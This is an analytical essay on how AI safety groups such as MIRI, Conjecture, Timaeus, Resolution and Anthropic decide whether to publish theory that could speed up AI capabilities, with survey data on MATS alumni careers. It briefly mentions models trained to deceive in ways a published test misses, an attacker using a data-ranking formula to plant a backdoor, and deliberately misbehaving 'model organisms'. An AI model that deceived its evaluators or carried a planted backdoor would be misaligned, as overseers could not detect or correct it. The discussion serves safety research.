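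MIRI also wanted its researchers to think more freely. Several of them, including Soares, reported that they flinched away from ideas whose effect on AI capabilities they hadn't yet considered. Soares feared that the ideas they were avoiding might include most of the deep insights they were looking for. MIRI had tried closed retreats, where everybody knew that no idea would be shared outside without a long process and everyone's active support. Researchers said they thought more freely there and their brainstorming went further.

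This is plausible but weak evidence. The researchers were judging their own thinking. A retreat also takes people away from visitors and email, so some of the benefit may not have come from secrecy. To isolate the effect of secrecy, MIRI would have needed to compare the ideas from closed retreats with the ideas from equally quiet open ones.

The last reason was focus. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to strangers takes time. Soares compared MIRI's work to that of Michael Faraday, who recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations. Soares thought that most scientists could reasonably have skipped Faraday's notebooks and waited for Maxwell's equations, and that MIRI was still at the notebook stage. He added that people who read MIRI's papers often misunderstood what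 the research was for, so they couldn't have been getting much from it.

Deep learning theorists could also make the argument about free thinking, but it's harder for them to claim that outsiders lose little when results are withheld. They study the kind of network that companies already train, and many academics work on the same questions. A half-finished theorem may be useful to an alignment researcher elsewhere or to an engineer, and another group is more likely to find it independently.

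### What secrecy cost

MIRI listed the drawbacks it expected. Besides losing feedback and having trouble recruiting, it would have fewer trial collaborations to help it find out who worked well with its staff. Researchers elsewhere working on the same problems would lose a collaborator. Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved money, and secrecy would create social difficulties and extra administration. MIRI planned to make up for some of the recruiting problem, wasn't very worried about slowing down outsiders, and expected to bear most of the other drawbacks in full. It still predicted that its research would go significantly faster overall.

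MIRI raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, 12% less than in 2017. The number of donors fell by 16% to 637, and the number of new donors fell by 27%. Most of the year's donors couldn't have been reacting to the policy of withholding results by default, because MIRI announced it only in late November. Cryptocurrency donations, which had been exceptionally high in 2017, fell by $1.2 million, more than the drop of about $0.7 million in total donations.

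The figures for 2020 fit MIRI's prediction better. In 2018, Open Philanthropy gave $1.4 million and everyone else gave about $3.7 million. By December 2020, according to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Open Philanthropy had given $4.38 million that year and everyone else about $2 million. MIRI had more money than in 2018 but depended much more on one funder. This shift is roughly what one would expect if small donors were put off by work they couldn't see, while a large funder could ask about it in private. But MIRI held no winter fundraiser in 2020, and the one in 2018 had raised $951,000, so the lack of a fundraiser could explain about half of the fall in other people's donations.

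MIRI relied on meeting people in person to recruit. In 2018 it ran eight workshops for programmers and computer scientists, which led to one full-time hire and four internships. It also spent about $170,000 more than planned on interns, who could see the private work and show what they could do. MIRI had hoped to add ten research staff by the end of 2019, but in its review of 2018 it had added three and thought six to eight was more likely. Few people have the skills MIRI wanted, so it might have missed the target under any publication policy, but the workshops show how a group can spend money to replace some of the publicity it would normally get from papers.

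Withholding results also deprived outsiders of a way to check MIRI's forecasts, a drawback MIRI hadn't listed. Scott Garrabrant, who led its older line of mathematical research, had predicted how much progress MIRI would make in five areas in 2018. The published work met his prediction in two areas and fell short in the other three. However, more of the year's research had stayed private than he expected, so MIRI warned readers not to treat the scores as a measure of its overall progress. It made no such predictions for 2019 because it couldn't tell what it would disclose.

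### What happened to the research

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about, the search for an alternative to gradient descent, had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject, or flaws in the underlying theory, and he didn't mention secrecy as a possible cause.

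The failure is weak evidence about whether secrecy was a good idea, because projects this ambitious usually fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a project fails 90% of the time if researchers publish as they go and 95% of the time if they work in private. Failure is then only about 1.06 times as likely under secrecy. A success would have been stronger evidence, because in this example success is twice as likely when researchers publish.

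Secrecy could still have contributed. MIRI had conceded that it would get less outside feedback, and if it made mistakes in carrying out the work, an outside reader might have caught some of them earlier. Soares also complained in 2020 that the work was moving too slowly for the time he thought remained before AGI. MIRI had expected secrecy to speed the work up, but either it didn't or the gain was too small. Nobody outside MIRI has the information to tell which.

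The policy did make the failure less useful to others. MIRI's update describes the project's aims in general terms but doesn't explain in technical detail what the researchers tried or why it disappointed them. Another group could spend years on the same approach without knowing that MIRI had already tried it. MIRI had some reason to be careful, because several of its staff still hoped to rescue the theory, and an idea that fails as a plan for alignment could still help make AI systems more capable. But a group that withholds results by default should also plan what to do with the projects it gives up on, and MIRI's published policy doesn't cover this.

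MIRI still published some of its research. In 2020 it highlighted Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", a new mathematical description of an agent and its surroundings. It also highlighted infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel that covers the case where none of the reasoner's hypotheses is true. MIRI said that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so its publications were a poor basis for funders to judge it.

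The case therefore provided little of the data Clark had hoped for. It shows that a group can withhold results by default for years and still raise money, but it gives no good estimate of how much secrecy hinders research or how much harm it prevents.

### A theorem under Conjecture's rules

Conjecture's policy covers only information that could speed up the development of AGI. It gives five examples of what employees should presume to be an infohazard. Three are code for training networks faster, techniques for doing so, and "a new specific theory" that leads to such techniques. The other two concern already published methods. Employees shouldn't let outsiders know that Conjecture has used such a method to train networks faster, or is even interested in doing so, because this would draw attention to the method.

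A hypothetical case illustrates the rules. A Conjecture researcher on a public project is studying how a small language model develops its internal features. She proves a theorem about the order in which features form, and realises that someone could use it to order training data so that a model learns in two-thirds of the usual time. She was trying to make models easier to understand, but she now has a specific theory that leads to faster training.

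She would take it privately to her project leader or to the infohazard coordinator, Connor Leahy, who was also Conjecture's chief executive. They could start a separate secret project to find out how dangerous the theorem was, so they didn't need to decide at once. Anyone could ask for a secret project, and Leahy was supposed to agree unless he could show why the case was too complicated to accept immediately. He and the project leader would discuss what the project covered, where the information was already written down, who knew it and who should know it, and which of three levels it belonged to.

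| Level | Who may know | What it takes to put a result there |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a list | A request, which the coordinator accepts by default |
| Private | Members of named groups, such as Conjecture and one other lab | Agreement of the coordinator and everyone on the secret project |
| Public | Everyone | Agreement of everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |

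If the theorem becomes secret, the project needs an access document that names everyone who knows about it and lists any details the group has agreed to share more widely. Existing notes go in a folder that only the people named in the document can open. These people discuss the theorem aloud where possible, since messages and documents leave copies. Conjecture warned staff that online documents keep deleted text in their editing history. Other employees may learn that the researcher has a secret project, but not what it is about.

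If a Conjecture researcher wanted a colleague to check her proof, she had to speak to the project leader first, and then the others on the list of people allowed to know about the work could object. Leahy would settle any objection, and he could veto a newcomer even if everyone else agreed. If she met someone at a conference with a similar idea, she could listen, but she couldn't discuss hers until she had gone through the same process. Conjecture considered this delay "a feature and not a bug".

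If she later wanted to tell researchers at another safety organisation, everyone on the list and Leahy would have to agree to make the theorem private. To publish it in a paper or on a forum, she would need everyone's agreement again and would have to consult trusted people outside Conjecture. In July 2022 the company was still asking people to take on this role, and was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hubinger and the alignment researcher John Wentworth, among others.

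Requiring unanimity makes publishing a result much harder than withholding it, especially for large projects. If each member has an independent 90% chance of agreeing to publish, all five members of a team will agree 59% of the time, but all ten members of a larger team will agree only 35% of the time. One cautious person can keep a safe and useful theorem private indefinitely. Publication can't be undone, so requiring unanimity makes sense if wrongly publishing a theorem would do much more harm than wrongly withholding one. But if alignment needs theory, as Murfet suspects, withholding a good theorem could also do great harm.

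A deliberate leak meant immediate dismissal, even for senior leaders. Employees and interns would sign nondisclosure agreements that restated the policy. Leahy decided whether a leak was deliberate, but he had to show his reasoning to the people who knew the secret. If he was the suspect, his co-founder Gabriel Alfour would judge the case, and Conjecture might bring in outsiders. The company treated mistakes differently and wanted staff to report them quickly so that it could improve the rules. This is sensible, because an employee who fears dismissal for an accidental leak has a good reason to hide it.

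### The arithmetic of keeping secrets

Conjecture justified restricting secrets to a few people with a short calculation. If each of 30 people keeps all of the company's secrets with probability p, the chance that all 30 do so is

p³⁰

This gives 74% when p is 99%, 21% when p is 95%, and 4% when p is 90%. Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company would get out. If only five people know a secret and each is 95% reliable, the chance that none of them leaks it is 0.95⁵, or 77%.

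Multiplying the probabilities assumes that people leak independently of one another, but people in a company share the same training, managers and habits. Suppose a company is equally likely to have a careful culture, where each person is 99% reliable, or a careless one, where each is 91% reliable. The average is still 95%, but the chance that all 30 people keep the secrets is (0.99³⁰ + 0.91³⁰)/2, or 40%, nearly twice the figure under independence. Conjecture's numbers are therefore probably too pessimistic for the reliability it assumed, but its conclusion still holds because 40% is too low for a dangerous secret.

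The calculation also leaves out time. Conjecture pointed out that it is easier to keep a secret for a month than for ten years. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping the secret in any given year, five people keep it for three years with probability 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. The number of people who know also tends to grow, because someone who leaves a project still knows about it. Showing the theorem to four outside reviewers, each 95% reliable, multiplies the chance of keeping it secret by 0.81.

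In the earlier formula for the value of a theory grant, s is the share of the harm that secrecy prevents. If a single leak undoes all the benefit of secrecy, s can't be higher than the chance that nobody leaks. With Conjecture's middle figure, s is at most 0.21 if the whole company knows the secret and at most 0.77 if five people do, even if no other group ever finds the theorem. The real limits are probably somewhat higher, because a remark to a friend counts as a leak in this calculation but might never reach anyone who could use it.

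### How secrecy affects the people who do the research

MIRI wanted its researchers to tell each other their ideas before worrying about the consequences, whereas Conjecture's rule for sharing information among colleagues was "need to know". Ideally, nobody at Conjecture without a reason to know would even know how many secret projects there were. A researcher who thinks more easily when she can talk freely would benefit from MIRI's policy, but might lose that benefit under Conjecture's.

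Conjecture recognised this problem in its own list of considerations, which includes the claim that 99% of ideas aren't solutions and that all of their value comes from sharing them. It also expected secrecy to be emotionally hard on its employees, who were mostly young immigrants and spent most of their social life with colleagues, often talking about work. People who felt isolated might be more likely to reveal a secret, so Conjecture considered giving everyone at least one project they could discuss, or letting a trusted friend know the outline of a secret one. It promised neither, but two staff members volunteered as confidants.

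The rules also gave Leahy a great deal of power. He had access to every secret and private project, while his employees might see only their own. An employee who feared that the company was advancing capabilities more than safety would have had trouble finding out whether this was true. Leahy could also slow down every secret project if he was too busy to answer, and the policy set no deadline for a reply.

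The policy also restricts only what Conjecture may reveal. The company would have to keep the theorem in the example secret, but the rules would let it use the theorem to train its own models faster. Conjecture was a business with investors, and in late 2022 it was building products, though it separately committed not to build models beyond the state of the art for those products. It would still have commercial reasons to hide a faster training method, and outsiders could not tell whether it was doing so for safety or for profit.

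### Procedures without many criteria

The rules are precise about who may know a secret but much less so about what should be secret. One reader objected online that Conjecture had published a process document and left the hard question, how to recognise an infohazard, to the judgement of project leaders and the coordinator. The objection is largely right. Apart from the five examples, the main test is whether a project "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress", in which case it should start as secret.

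This test is far too broad for deep learning theory, since almost any account of how networks learn could conceivably help someone train them. Conjecture also told employees that they could discuss an idea openly if it helped alignment and had only a low chance of making AI systems more capable. A theorist whose result has a small chance of being useful to companies could therefore hide it under the first instruction or discuss it under the second.

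The five examples work well for some of the results discussed earlier. The tuning method µP would clearly count as an infohazard, because it came from a specific theory and made it cheaper to train a large model well. Induction heads are a harder case. Researchers first described them to explain how existing models work, and the finding didn't show how to train a network faster. Yet tasks based on induction heads later helped Fu and his colleagues design H3. A researcher who relied on the examples alone would probably have published the finding, while one who applied the broad test would have kept it secret, along with most other interpretability research.

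It may not be possible to write much better criteria. If Soares was right that the consequences of an insight are unpredictable, a precise rule would often be wrong, and leaving doubtful cases to a person may be the best an organisation can do. But the policy then depends heavily on who that person is and whether anyone checks the decisions afterwards. Conjecture planned to review the policy every three months, mainly to find out whether the rules were clear. It doesn't appear to have published how many results it withheld or released, though it could have done so without revealing the results themselves.

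### Who followed, and whether the policies survive

Conjecture had published its rules partly so that others would copy them. Four months later, *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) reported that many people had supported the policy in conversation, but no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one. As far as Conjecture knew, one had done so privately. MIRI had announced its own policy four years earlier, but had published nothing like Conjecture's detailed procedures. In a comment on the forum version of the retrospective (Leahy, Black and colleagues' *Conjecture*, 2022), Ben Pace counted the infohazard policy among the company's more thoughtful work, though he disagreed with some of what he had read.

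Other groups had little incentive to follow. Much of the benefit of withholding a dangerous theorem goes to the rest of the world, while the group that withholds it loses credit, feedback and perhaps funding. Conjecture hoped that shared rules would let organisations talk to each other more freely, because each would know how the other treated secrets. But the rules only help with this once several organisations have adopted them, so the first to do so gets little in return.

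Conjecture also admitted in the retrospective that most of its work so far had made no meaningful progress on alignment. As with MIRI, this isn't good evidence against secrecy. The policy was only four months old, and Conjecture blamed other things, such as spending months polishing its posts and making its research easy for funders to understand. It decided to publish faster and accept more mistakes because it wanted outside criticism. But it made an exception for infohazards, so the work with the highest stakes would go without that criticism.

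MIRI doesn't seem to have withdrawn its policy. In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee wrote that MIRI adopted closed-by-default research "years ago" for fear of speeding up progress towards superintelligence, but didn't mention ending it. The employee thought a critic had slightly exaggerated how much work MIRI withheld for this reason, and said the policy wasn't why MIRI publishes no complete list of its outputs. The policy probably matters much less now, because MIRI concentrates on communications and policy work. In a forum discussion that Roko started, a member of MIRI's communications team described its remaining alignment research as "much less than before".

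It is less clear whether Conjecture's rules are still in force. The company also put them on its website as a standing document, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022). This version is dated July 2022 but appears to be later than the original, because it replaces most of the names in the coordinator's line of succession with job titles. In the original, Conjecture promised that after some months' trial it would provide better guidelines for deciding what should be secret. The standing version includes neither this promise nor the guidelines, and it no longer suggests names for the outside reviewers.

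It also still names Leahy as coordinator. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he led Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence. Under the standing version, his role should pass to whoever succeeded him as chief executive, but Conjecture doesn't seem to have announced whether it did. His departure also shows a weakness of having a single coordinator, since the one person with access to every secret has left and still knows whatever he learned there.

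## Reviewing results one at a time before publication

MIRI and Conjecture keep results secret by default. Timaeus, Resolution and Anthropic have each described a middle course, in which they judge projects or results one at a time. This avoids hiding harmless work, but it requires someone to judge each case and a rule for when the judge is unsure.

### What Timaeus promised

When Timaeus announced itself in October 2023, a reader worried that interpretability might make AI dangerously powerful long before anyone understood how to direct it, and asked whether Timaeus was considering a policy of not publishing by default. Timaeus replied that its policy was "not publish-by-default", that its current projects didn't pose a significant risk of spillover, and that it would keep deciding project by project. It also promised to have "institutional forms" for handling the risk by the end of its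 research sprint.

The reply could mean that Timaeus intended to withhold work unless someone made a case for releasing it, as MIRI did, or that it had no default. The difference hardly mattered while Timaeus thought all its projects were safe, but it would matter as soon as Timaeus had doubts about one.

In its first progress report, in February 2024, Timaeus promises to publish incremental progress regularly and lists a software package, with introductory notebooks, that lets anyone use its methods. Neither that report nor the one Timaeus published a year later mentions the institutional forms or any result that the group held back. The forms may still have existed, since a group has some reason to keep quiet about what it withholds. But Timaeus could have disclosed that it had a procedure without revealing any result. Without that disclosure, outsiders can't tell whether it kept its promise.

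Judging whole projects also works badly when the projects change. In early 2024 Timaeus was studying a language model with three million parameters. By February 2025 it had applied its methods to models with billions of parameters, planned to reach tens of billions that year, and hoped eventually to find better ways of choosing data for RLHF. A 2023 judgement that the work was low-risk is a poor guide to work on that scale.

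A single project can also produce both safe and risky results. In 2025 Timaeus was working with the UK AI Security Institute on how far a trained model can be compressed, because a smaller file is easier to steal. A proof that no one can compress a model beyond some limit would be fairly safe to publish, but a proof that showed how to reach the limit would be worth money to companies, since smaller models cost less to run. Whoever approved the project would therefore have to review each result before publication.

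### Resolution and Anthropic

Resolution, by contrast, says in its launch announcement that it will publish openly and fast by default, "subject to dual-use review", because openness makes it easier to collaborate with other organisations. It doesn't say who will do the review, what test they will apply or who will settle disagreements. When it later announced its grant, it didn't mention publication. Resolution is only a few months old and may still be working this out.

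The choice of reviewer matters because Resolution's research directors are largely autonomous. A director who reviewed their own team's papers would have an interest in publishing them. The directors report to Irving, who could apply one standard to everyone, but he is also responsible for showing funders that the organisation produces results. An outside reviewer would have neither conflict of interest but might be hard to find.

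Anthropic has been more specific about its test, which weighs each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of accelerating capabilities. It assesses releases separately and doesn't regard any area of research as automatically safe to publish. Difficult cases go through a formal infohazard review, though its details don't seem to be public. As with Conjecture's policy, withholding a result wouldn't stop the company from using it.

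| | Timaeus (2023) | Resolution (2026) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it judges | Each project | Work it intends to publish | Each release |
| Starting point | No presumption that it will publish | Publish openly and fast | No area is automatically safe |
| Stated test | Whether the project poses a significant risk of spillover | None announced | Safety benefit against the risk of acceleration |
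| Stated procedure for hard cases | "Institutional forms", promised but not described | Dual-use review, not described | Formal infohazard review |

### What the default decides

A default to publish or withhold matters only when reviewers can't tell whether a result is safe or dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers look at 100 results. They correctly judge 65 to be safe and 5 to be dangerous, but can't decide about the other 30, of which 3 are dangerous. Publishing all 30 would release 27 safe results and 3 dangerous ones, so it is better than withholding them only if a dangerous result does less than nine times as much harm as a safe one does good.

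The default also determines what happens when reviewers are too busy to read a paper properly. Resolution's rule seems to err towards publishing such papers, because an objector has to show that a paper is dangerous. MIRI's rule errs towards withholding them, because the authors have to show that publication is worthwhile.

But "subject to dual-use review" could also mean that nothing appears until a reviewer approves it. A reviewer's doubts would then be enough to stop a paper, and Resolution would be more cautious than its announcement suggests. Timaeus's phrase is unclear on the same point. Both groups would have to decide whether approval is required before they could apply their rules to a theorem that a reviewer had doubts about.

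### The debate over interpretability

The closest comparable debate is about mechanistic interpretability, which began partly because of H3, the architecture whose designers borrowed tests from that field. In a comment under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan recalled that H3 had alarmed safety researchers on Twitter, which led to a discussion with his colleague Marius Hobbhahn. Chan didn't think H3 itself should change anyone's mind much. He and Hobbhahn later wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023).

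Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways interpretability could advance capabilities. An attempt to make a network easier to understand might also make it work better, though they knew of no case of this happening. A finding might inspire someone else's design. Work on induction heads was a core motivation for two capabilities papers, which Hobbhahn and Chan confirmed with the researchers who wrote them. A good tool might also speed up ordinary development by quickly showing engineers whether a model had learned what they wanted. A theory of how data shape a model would probably advance capabilities in this third way.

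Apart from the two papers, they thought interpretability had produced very few capability gains that wouldn't have happened anyway. This didn't reassure them much, because they expected a tool to become useful to companies at about the same rate as it became useful for alignment, so the tools may have done little harm only because they weren't good yet. By contrast, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a more recent defence of the field, credits sustained study of attention with numerous fundamental improvements to models, though it concedes that much of this analysis was informal.

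Soares took a similar view in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He supported the research, guessed that it wasn't close to any insight that would significantly improve capabilities, and thought secrecy would slow the field's growth. But he expected that a field successful enough to matter for safety would first stumble on serious capability improvements, and that its researchers would have to start working in private before that happened. He wanted them to build a network across organisations, whose members would share findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

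This advice is hard to follow because it depends on recognising the right moment. Hobbhahn and Chan point out that most findings have little effect and a few have an enormous one, so several harmless publications don't show that the next will be harmless. If one result in fifty were seriously dangerous, a group would have about a 90% chance of publishing five results without incident (0.98⁵).

### Reasons for openness, and the replies

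One reason to publish is that other people find mistakes. Hobbhahn and Chan add that researchers take more care over their work when they expect strangers to read it. A few trusted colleagues can check a proof, so a theorist may lose less from secrecy than an experimenter. But a commenter under Soares's essay argued that picturing research as leading to one big insight makes secrecy seem less harmful than it is. The commenter pointed out that interpretability also consists of tools, which improve when thousands of people use them and complain, and would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if it meant everybody could easily look inside their models.

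Theoretical work also requires tools. Timaeus's estimates of the learning coefficient λ depend on software and on settings that the group found hard to choose for large models. If outsiders can run the same code on their own models, they may find where the estimates go wrong.

Some work should be withheld even when spillover isn't a concern. Hobbhahn and Chan warn that once a test for deception is public, companies may train their models to pass it, and the models may then deceive in ways the test doesn't catch. They suggest keeping some safety tests in reserve.

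A second reason to publish is recruitment. Newcomers outside the right social circles can't read a private document, and academics need publications for their careers. In the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, an academic with students at the University of Melbourne argued for recruiting other academics aggressively, because they were going to publish something anyway and alignment work would be better than capabilities work. The commenter conceded that the recruits would move towards dual-use topics and weaken any norm about what to publish.

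James Payor, another commenter, thought the field was seeking prestige from the wrong people, because capabilities researchers give the most credit to whatever helps them most. He admired Anthropic's research on how Transformers work internally but thought publishing it had probably been "pretty harmful", citing Hyena as an example of work it had inspired. He would rather recruit through workshops where the organisers choose the guests. When someone asked how researchers could share work privately beyond a single organisation, he said he had no good answer, especially for people working alone. Soares's network would be one, but someone would have to build it.

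The third reason is that safety research can't make a frontier model safer until the people who train the model use it. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he hopes companies will try to replicate Resolution's findings on their own systems. Sharing the findings privately would probably work less well, because Resolution can't see most of what a company does and so doesn't know which teams would benefit, and because a private warning is easier to ignore than a public one.

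Hobbhahn and Chan also suggest that if AI is going to improve anyway, progress through understanding would be better than progress through trial and error, because the resulting models might be easier to inspect. They doubt this advantage would last, since engineers would soon modify the new designs by trial and error too. A commenter added that a system can be built entirely from well-understood parts and still not be understood as a whole.

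### Whether a small field gains more than a large one

Some commenters thought all these considerations were minor compared with the difference in field size. Very few people worked on interpretability and very many on capabilities, so they expected publishing to help interpretability more. Whether it does depends on how a result helps. One rough estimate is that there are 300 alignment researchers and 100,000 people working on capabilities. If a result saves each group ten person-years of work, it adds about 3% to the year's alignment research and 0.01% to capabilities. If it instead makes everyone 1% more productive, both groups speed up by 1% and the smaller field gains no advantage.

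A solution to a particular alignment problem resembles the first case, but a general theory of how networks learn is closer to the second because anyone who trains a network can use it. The argument from numbers is therefore weakest for the most ambitious theories.

One commenter extended the optimistic view to statistical learning theory, arguing that researchers who aren't trying to get better performance out of training probably won't do so by accident, because it is difficult and many people are already trying. Another replied that the physicists who first studied nuclear fission weren't trying to make weapons. The two also discussed betting on whether engineers would name any work by Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, among the ten most useful things to read. Surveying engineers about theory would also be worthwhile, since it would replace some of the guesswork about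 what they use.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether researchers can choose safer topics instead of hiding dangerous results. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose opinion appears in Hobbhahn and Chan's essay, thought that anyone whose work would do harm if published should probably have worked on something else. He thought it was worth asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher, but that trying to trace indirect effects would paralyse people. Stephen Casper, another contributor, also preferred to avoid work that was too risky to publish. He noted that many methods of making a network easier to understand make it perform worse, and that publishing those methods is especially worthwhile.

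A contributor called Lucius doubted that the choice exists. He thought that alignment would need people to understand a language model well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that anyone who understood that much would probably see how to build something far better. He therefore wanted alignment groups to agree on confidentiality rules and how to vet each other before they had anything dangerous to share.

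Lucius's standard seems too high for much of the theory in dispute. Murfet and Troiani's work on which programs a learner prefers may help people anticipate dangerous solutions, even though it comes nowhere near meeting that standard. Nanda's advice works well for a topic like that, but less well for the relation between training data and behaviour, where alignment and capabilities researchers need the same answer. A group that avoided this second topic would give up one of the main things safety funders hope to get from theory.

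### Matching the audience to the risk

Hobbhahn and Chan propose varying the audience. Researchers can send a draft to a few trusted people, post it on a forum where many readers care about alignment, put it on a public server for academic papers, or submit it to a conference. Each step reaches more people, a smaller share of whom care about alignment. Hobbhahn and Chan advise starting with the trusted few when a result might help capabilities a lot, and publishing widely when it probably won't.

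They would be most careful with foundational insights, which can lead to new architectures or training methods. They see less risk in techniques that only detect what a model is doing, and very little in more evidence for a known finding. They tell junior researchers to ask someone senior when unsure, and not to worry much about a first project that has no mentor. This is good advice for a student, but it doesn't help Irving or Murfet, who are the senior people others would ask.

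Posting on the forum also limits readership less than it seems to. Hobbhahn and Chan mention that some of Nanda's work reached many academics after a thread about it spread on Twitter. The small circle is the only one of the four audiences that authors can really control, and only if nobody forwards the draft.

### An invented result

Suppose a theory group discovers a formula that uses measurements of a trained model to rank every training document by how much it contributes to a chosen behaviour. In tests on a model with two billion parameters, the group removes the 1% of documents that the formula ranks highest for flattery, retrains the model, and finds that it flatters users half as often. Nobody has a formula this good, but Wang and Murfet's patterning is an early step towards one.

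The group wanted to reduce flattery, but the formula works for any measurable behaviour. A company could use it to find which documents make a model better at programming and then collect more of them, and an attacker could use it to find which documents would plant a backdoor.

Under Timaeus's 2023 policy, the authors might publish without asking anyone again if Timaeus had cleared the project when it was a study of three-million-parameter models. If they did ask, and "not publish-by-default" meant that they had to justify publication, they would need to argue that the benefit of removing flattery and worse behaviour outweighed the help to companies. They might fail because nobody can measure either.

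At Resolution, the paper would go to dual-use review. A competent reviewer would surely notice the programming example, but would find it harder to judge whether the formula beats the methods companies already have for choosing data. If the reviewer couldn't tell, Resolution would publish the paper under a rule that reviewers must justify any objection, but not under a rule that authors need the reviewer's approval.

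Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Let publication be worth 1 to safety, and let it do 4 of harm if the formula would substantially speed up capabilities at a frontier lab. If p is the chance that it would, the value of publishing is

1 − 4p

This is positive when p is below 25%. A reviewer who estimates that p is between 20% and 30% has no clear answer, so the default applies.

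The reviewer could also test the formula before deciding. The group might use it to choose programming and mathematics data, train a medium-sized model on that data, and compare the result with existing methods. Some safety researchers already recommend measuring a new safety method's effect on general capabilities as well as on safety. Suppose the test catches 80% of dangerous results, wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and causes a loss of 0.05 from the money and time it takes.

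| Chance that the formula is dangerous | Publish now | Withhold | Test, then publish if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.20 | 0 | +0.55 |
| 30% | −0.20 | 0 | +0.40 |

With these numbers, testing is better than following either default, but the advantage depends heavily on the quality of the test. If the test caught only 40% of dangerous results, its value at p = 30% would fall to +0.04. A real test might well be that poor, because data that help a medium-sized model may not help a much larger one, and the reviewers can't try every use a company might think of.

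The group could also publish only the list of documents that encourage flattery and keep the formula private. Developers could then remove those documents, and outsiders could check the claim by retraining a model without them. This would preserve much of the immediate benefit, but nobody else could apply the method to a new kind of misbehaviour or find an error in the derivation.

Sharing the formula with safety staff at a few companies would get it to the people who train models, as Irving wants. But those staff work alongside colleagues who would like to use it for programming, and the group could not see how it was used. The group could ask for a written promise to use the formula only for safety, but this would be hard to enforce and would exclude any company that refused.

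If the group withheld the formula, it would also have to decide when to reconsider. Wang and Murfet have already published their method for small models, so other researchers have a starting point and may catch up. Reviewing the decision every few months would be enough to notice if they do. Neither Timaeus nor Resolution has said publicly that it would reconsider a result it had withheld.

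## Movement of theorists between safety programmes and AI companies

A group that withheld the flattery formula could still lose the researcher who derived it to an AI company. A nondisclosure agreement might stop her from sharing the formula, but she would still know that such a formula exists and have the skills she used to find it. Safety programmes can also prepare theorists who never worked on anything dangerous for jobs improving capabilities. A programme may teach a pure mathematician how companies train language models, help her publish and introduce her to people in the field, which makes her a better candidate for those jobs as well as for safety jobs.

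Safety funders pay for a lot of training. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, reports that its team for training programmes, career advice and similar projects gave away over $150 million in 2025. If even a small share of the people these projects help go on to work on capabilities, a strict publication policy will prevent only part of the spillover into capabilities research.

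### Where MATS alumni work

The best data come from MATS, the training programme that Kidd co-directs. In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, the last of which ran in summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control (keeping AI systems in check even if they are misaligned), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4%) was working on capabilities.

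MATS originally published a figure of 7%, based on five people. It then found that two of them hadn't finished the programme by the cutoff date and another two had replied after it collected the data. Including those two late replies would give 3 out of 74, or 4%, but MATS thought this would be misleading because it had left out other late replies.

A bigger problem is the 85 or so people who didn't reply, since someone who has left for a capabilities job may not want to tell a safety programme. If a tenth of them had taken such jobs, the true share would be about 6%, and if a fifth had, it would be about 11%.

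Later figures suggest that the survey did miss some alumni working in capabilities. In the comments on the Coefficient Giving essay, someone who presumably works at MATS, since they refer to "our alumni", says that its long-term career data show eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. The 2024 survey found 35 for every one among people with jobs or internships in either field. Some alumni may have changed jobs since 2024, or MATS may have defined the roles differently.

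MATS reported that 80% of its alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. More than 200 of them were at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and several nonprofits. These figures don't show how many safety researchers work at companies, or what the other 20% of alumni do.

An online analysis of a MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025 appears to show where alumni work, but its figures are hard to believe. It places 94% of the 18 respondents in one recent cohort at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs. Either the two categories overlap almost completely or someone miscoded the responses. The survey was also voluntary, and according to the analysis, its 123 respondents were heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

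Nobody seems to have published a similar survey of programmes that mainly train physicists and mathematicians. MATS is an imperfect substitute because theory was only one of its five research tracks in 2026. The PIBBSS fellowship supports more basic research, but Kidd, in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, puts one of its cohorts at 12 fellows, compared with 90 at MATS. In a cohort of 12, one person leaving for a frontier lab would change the result by about eight percentage points, so a useful survey would have to combine several years and programmes.

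### Safety jobs at AI companies

MATS said that alumni on safety teams at frontier labs generally described their work as alignment or control, though some also ticked capabilities. One respondent was about to pause a PhD to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic, which builds "model organisms", models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. The respondent hoped to contribute to alignment but also wanted savings and engineering experience at a frontier lab. This is a safety job, but after a year or two the respondent would also be well qualified to work on capabilities.

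Kidd doubts that safety work can be separated from capabilities work at all. In a podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he said that "all safety work is capabilities work". Like Nielsen, he gave RLHF as his example. He could imagine safety research having no effect on capabilities only if it were done in a sealed laboratory with enormous resources and a completely trustworthy staff.

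Job titles don't reveal what a person's work will lead to, but they provide some evidence. A Long-Term Future Fund manager has claimed that research does about ten times as much for its intended goal as for an incidental one. If that is right, a person's move from a safety team to a capabilities team makes a considerable difference. Surveys should therefore record both employer and role, and be repeated a few years later.

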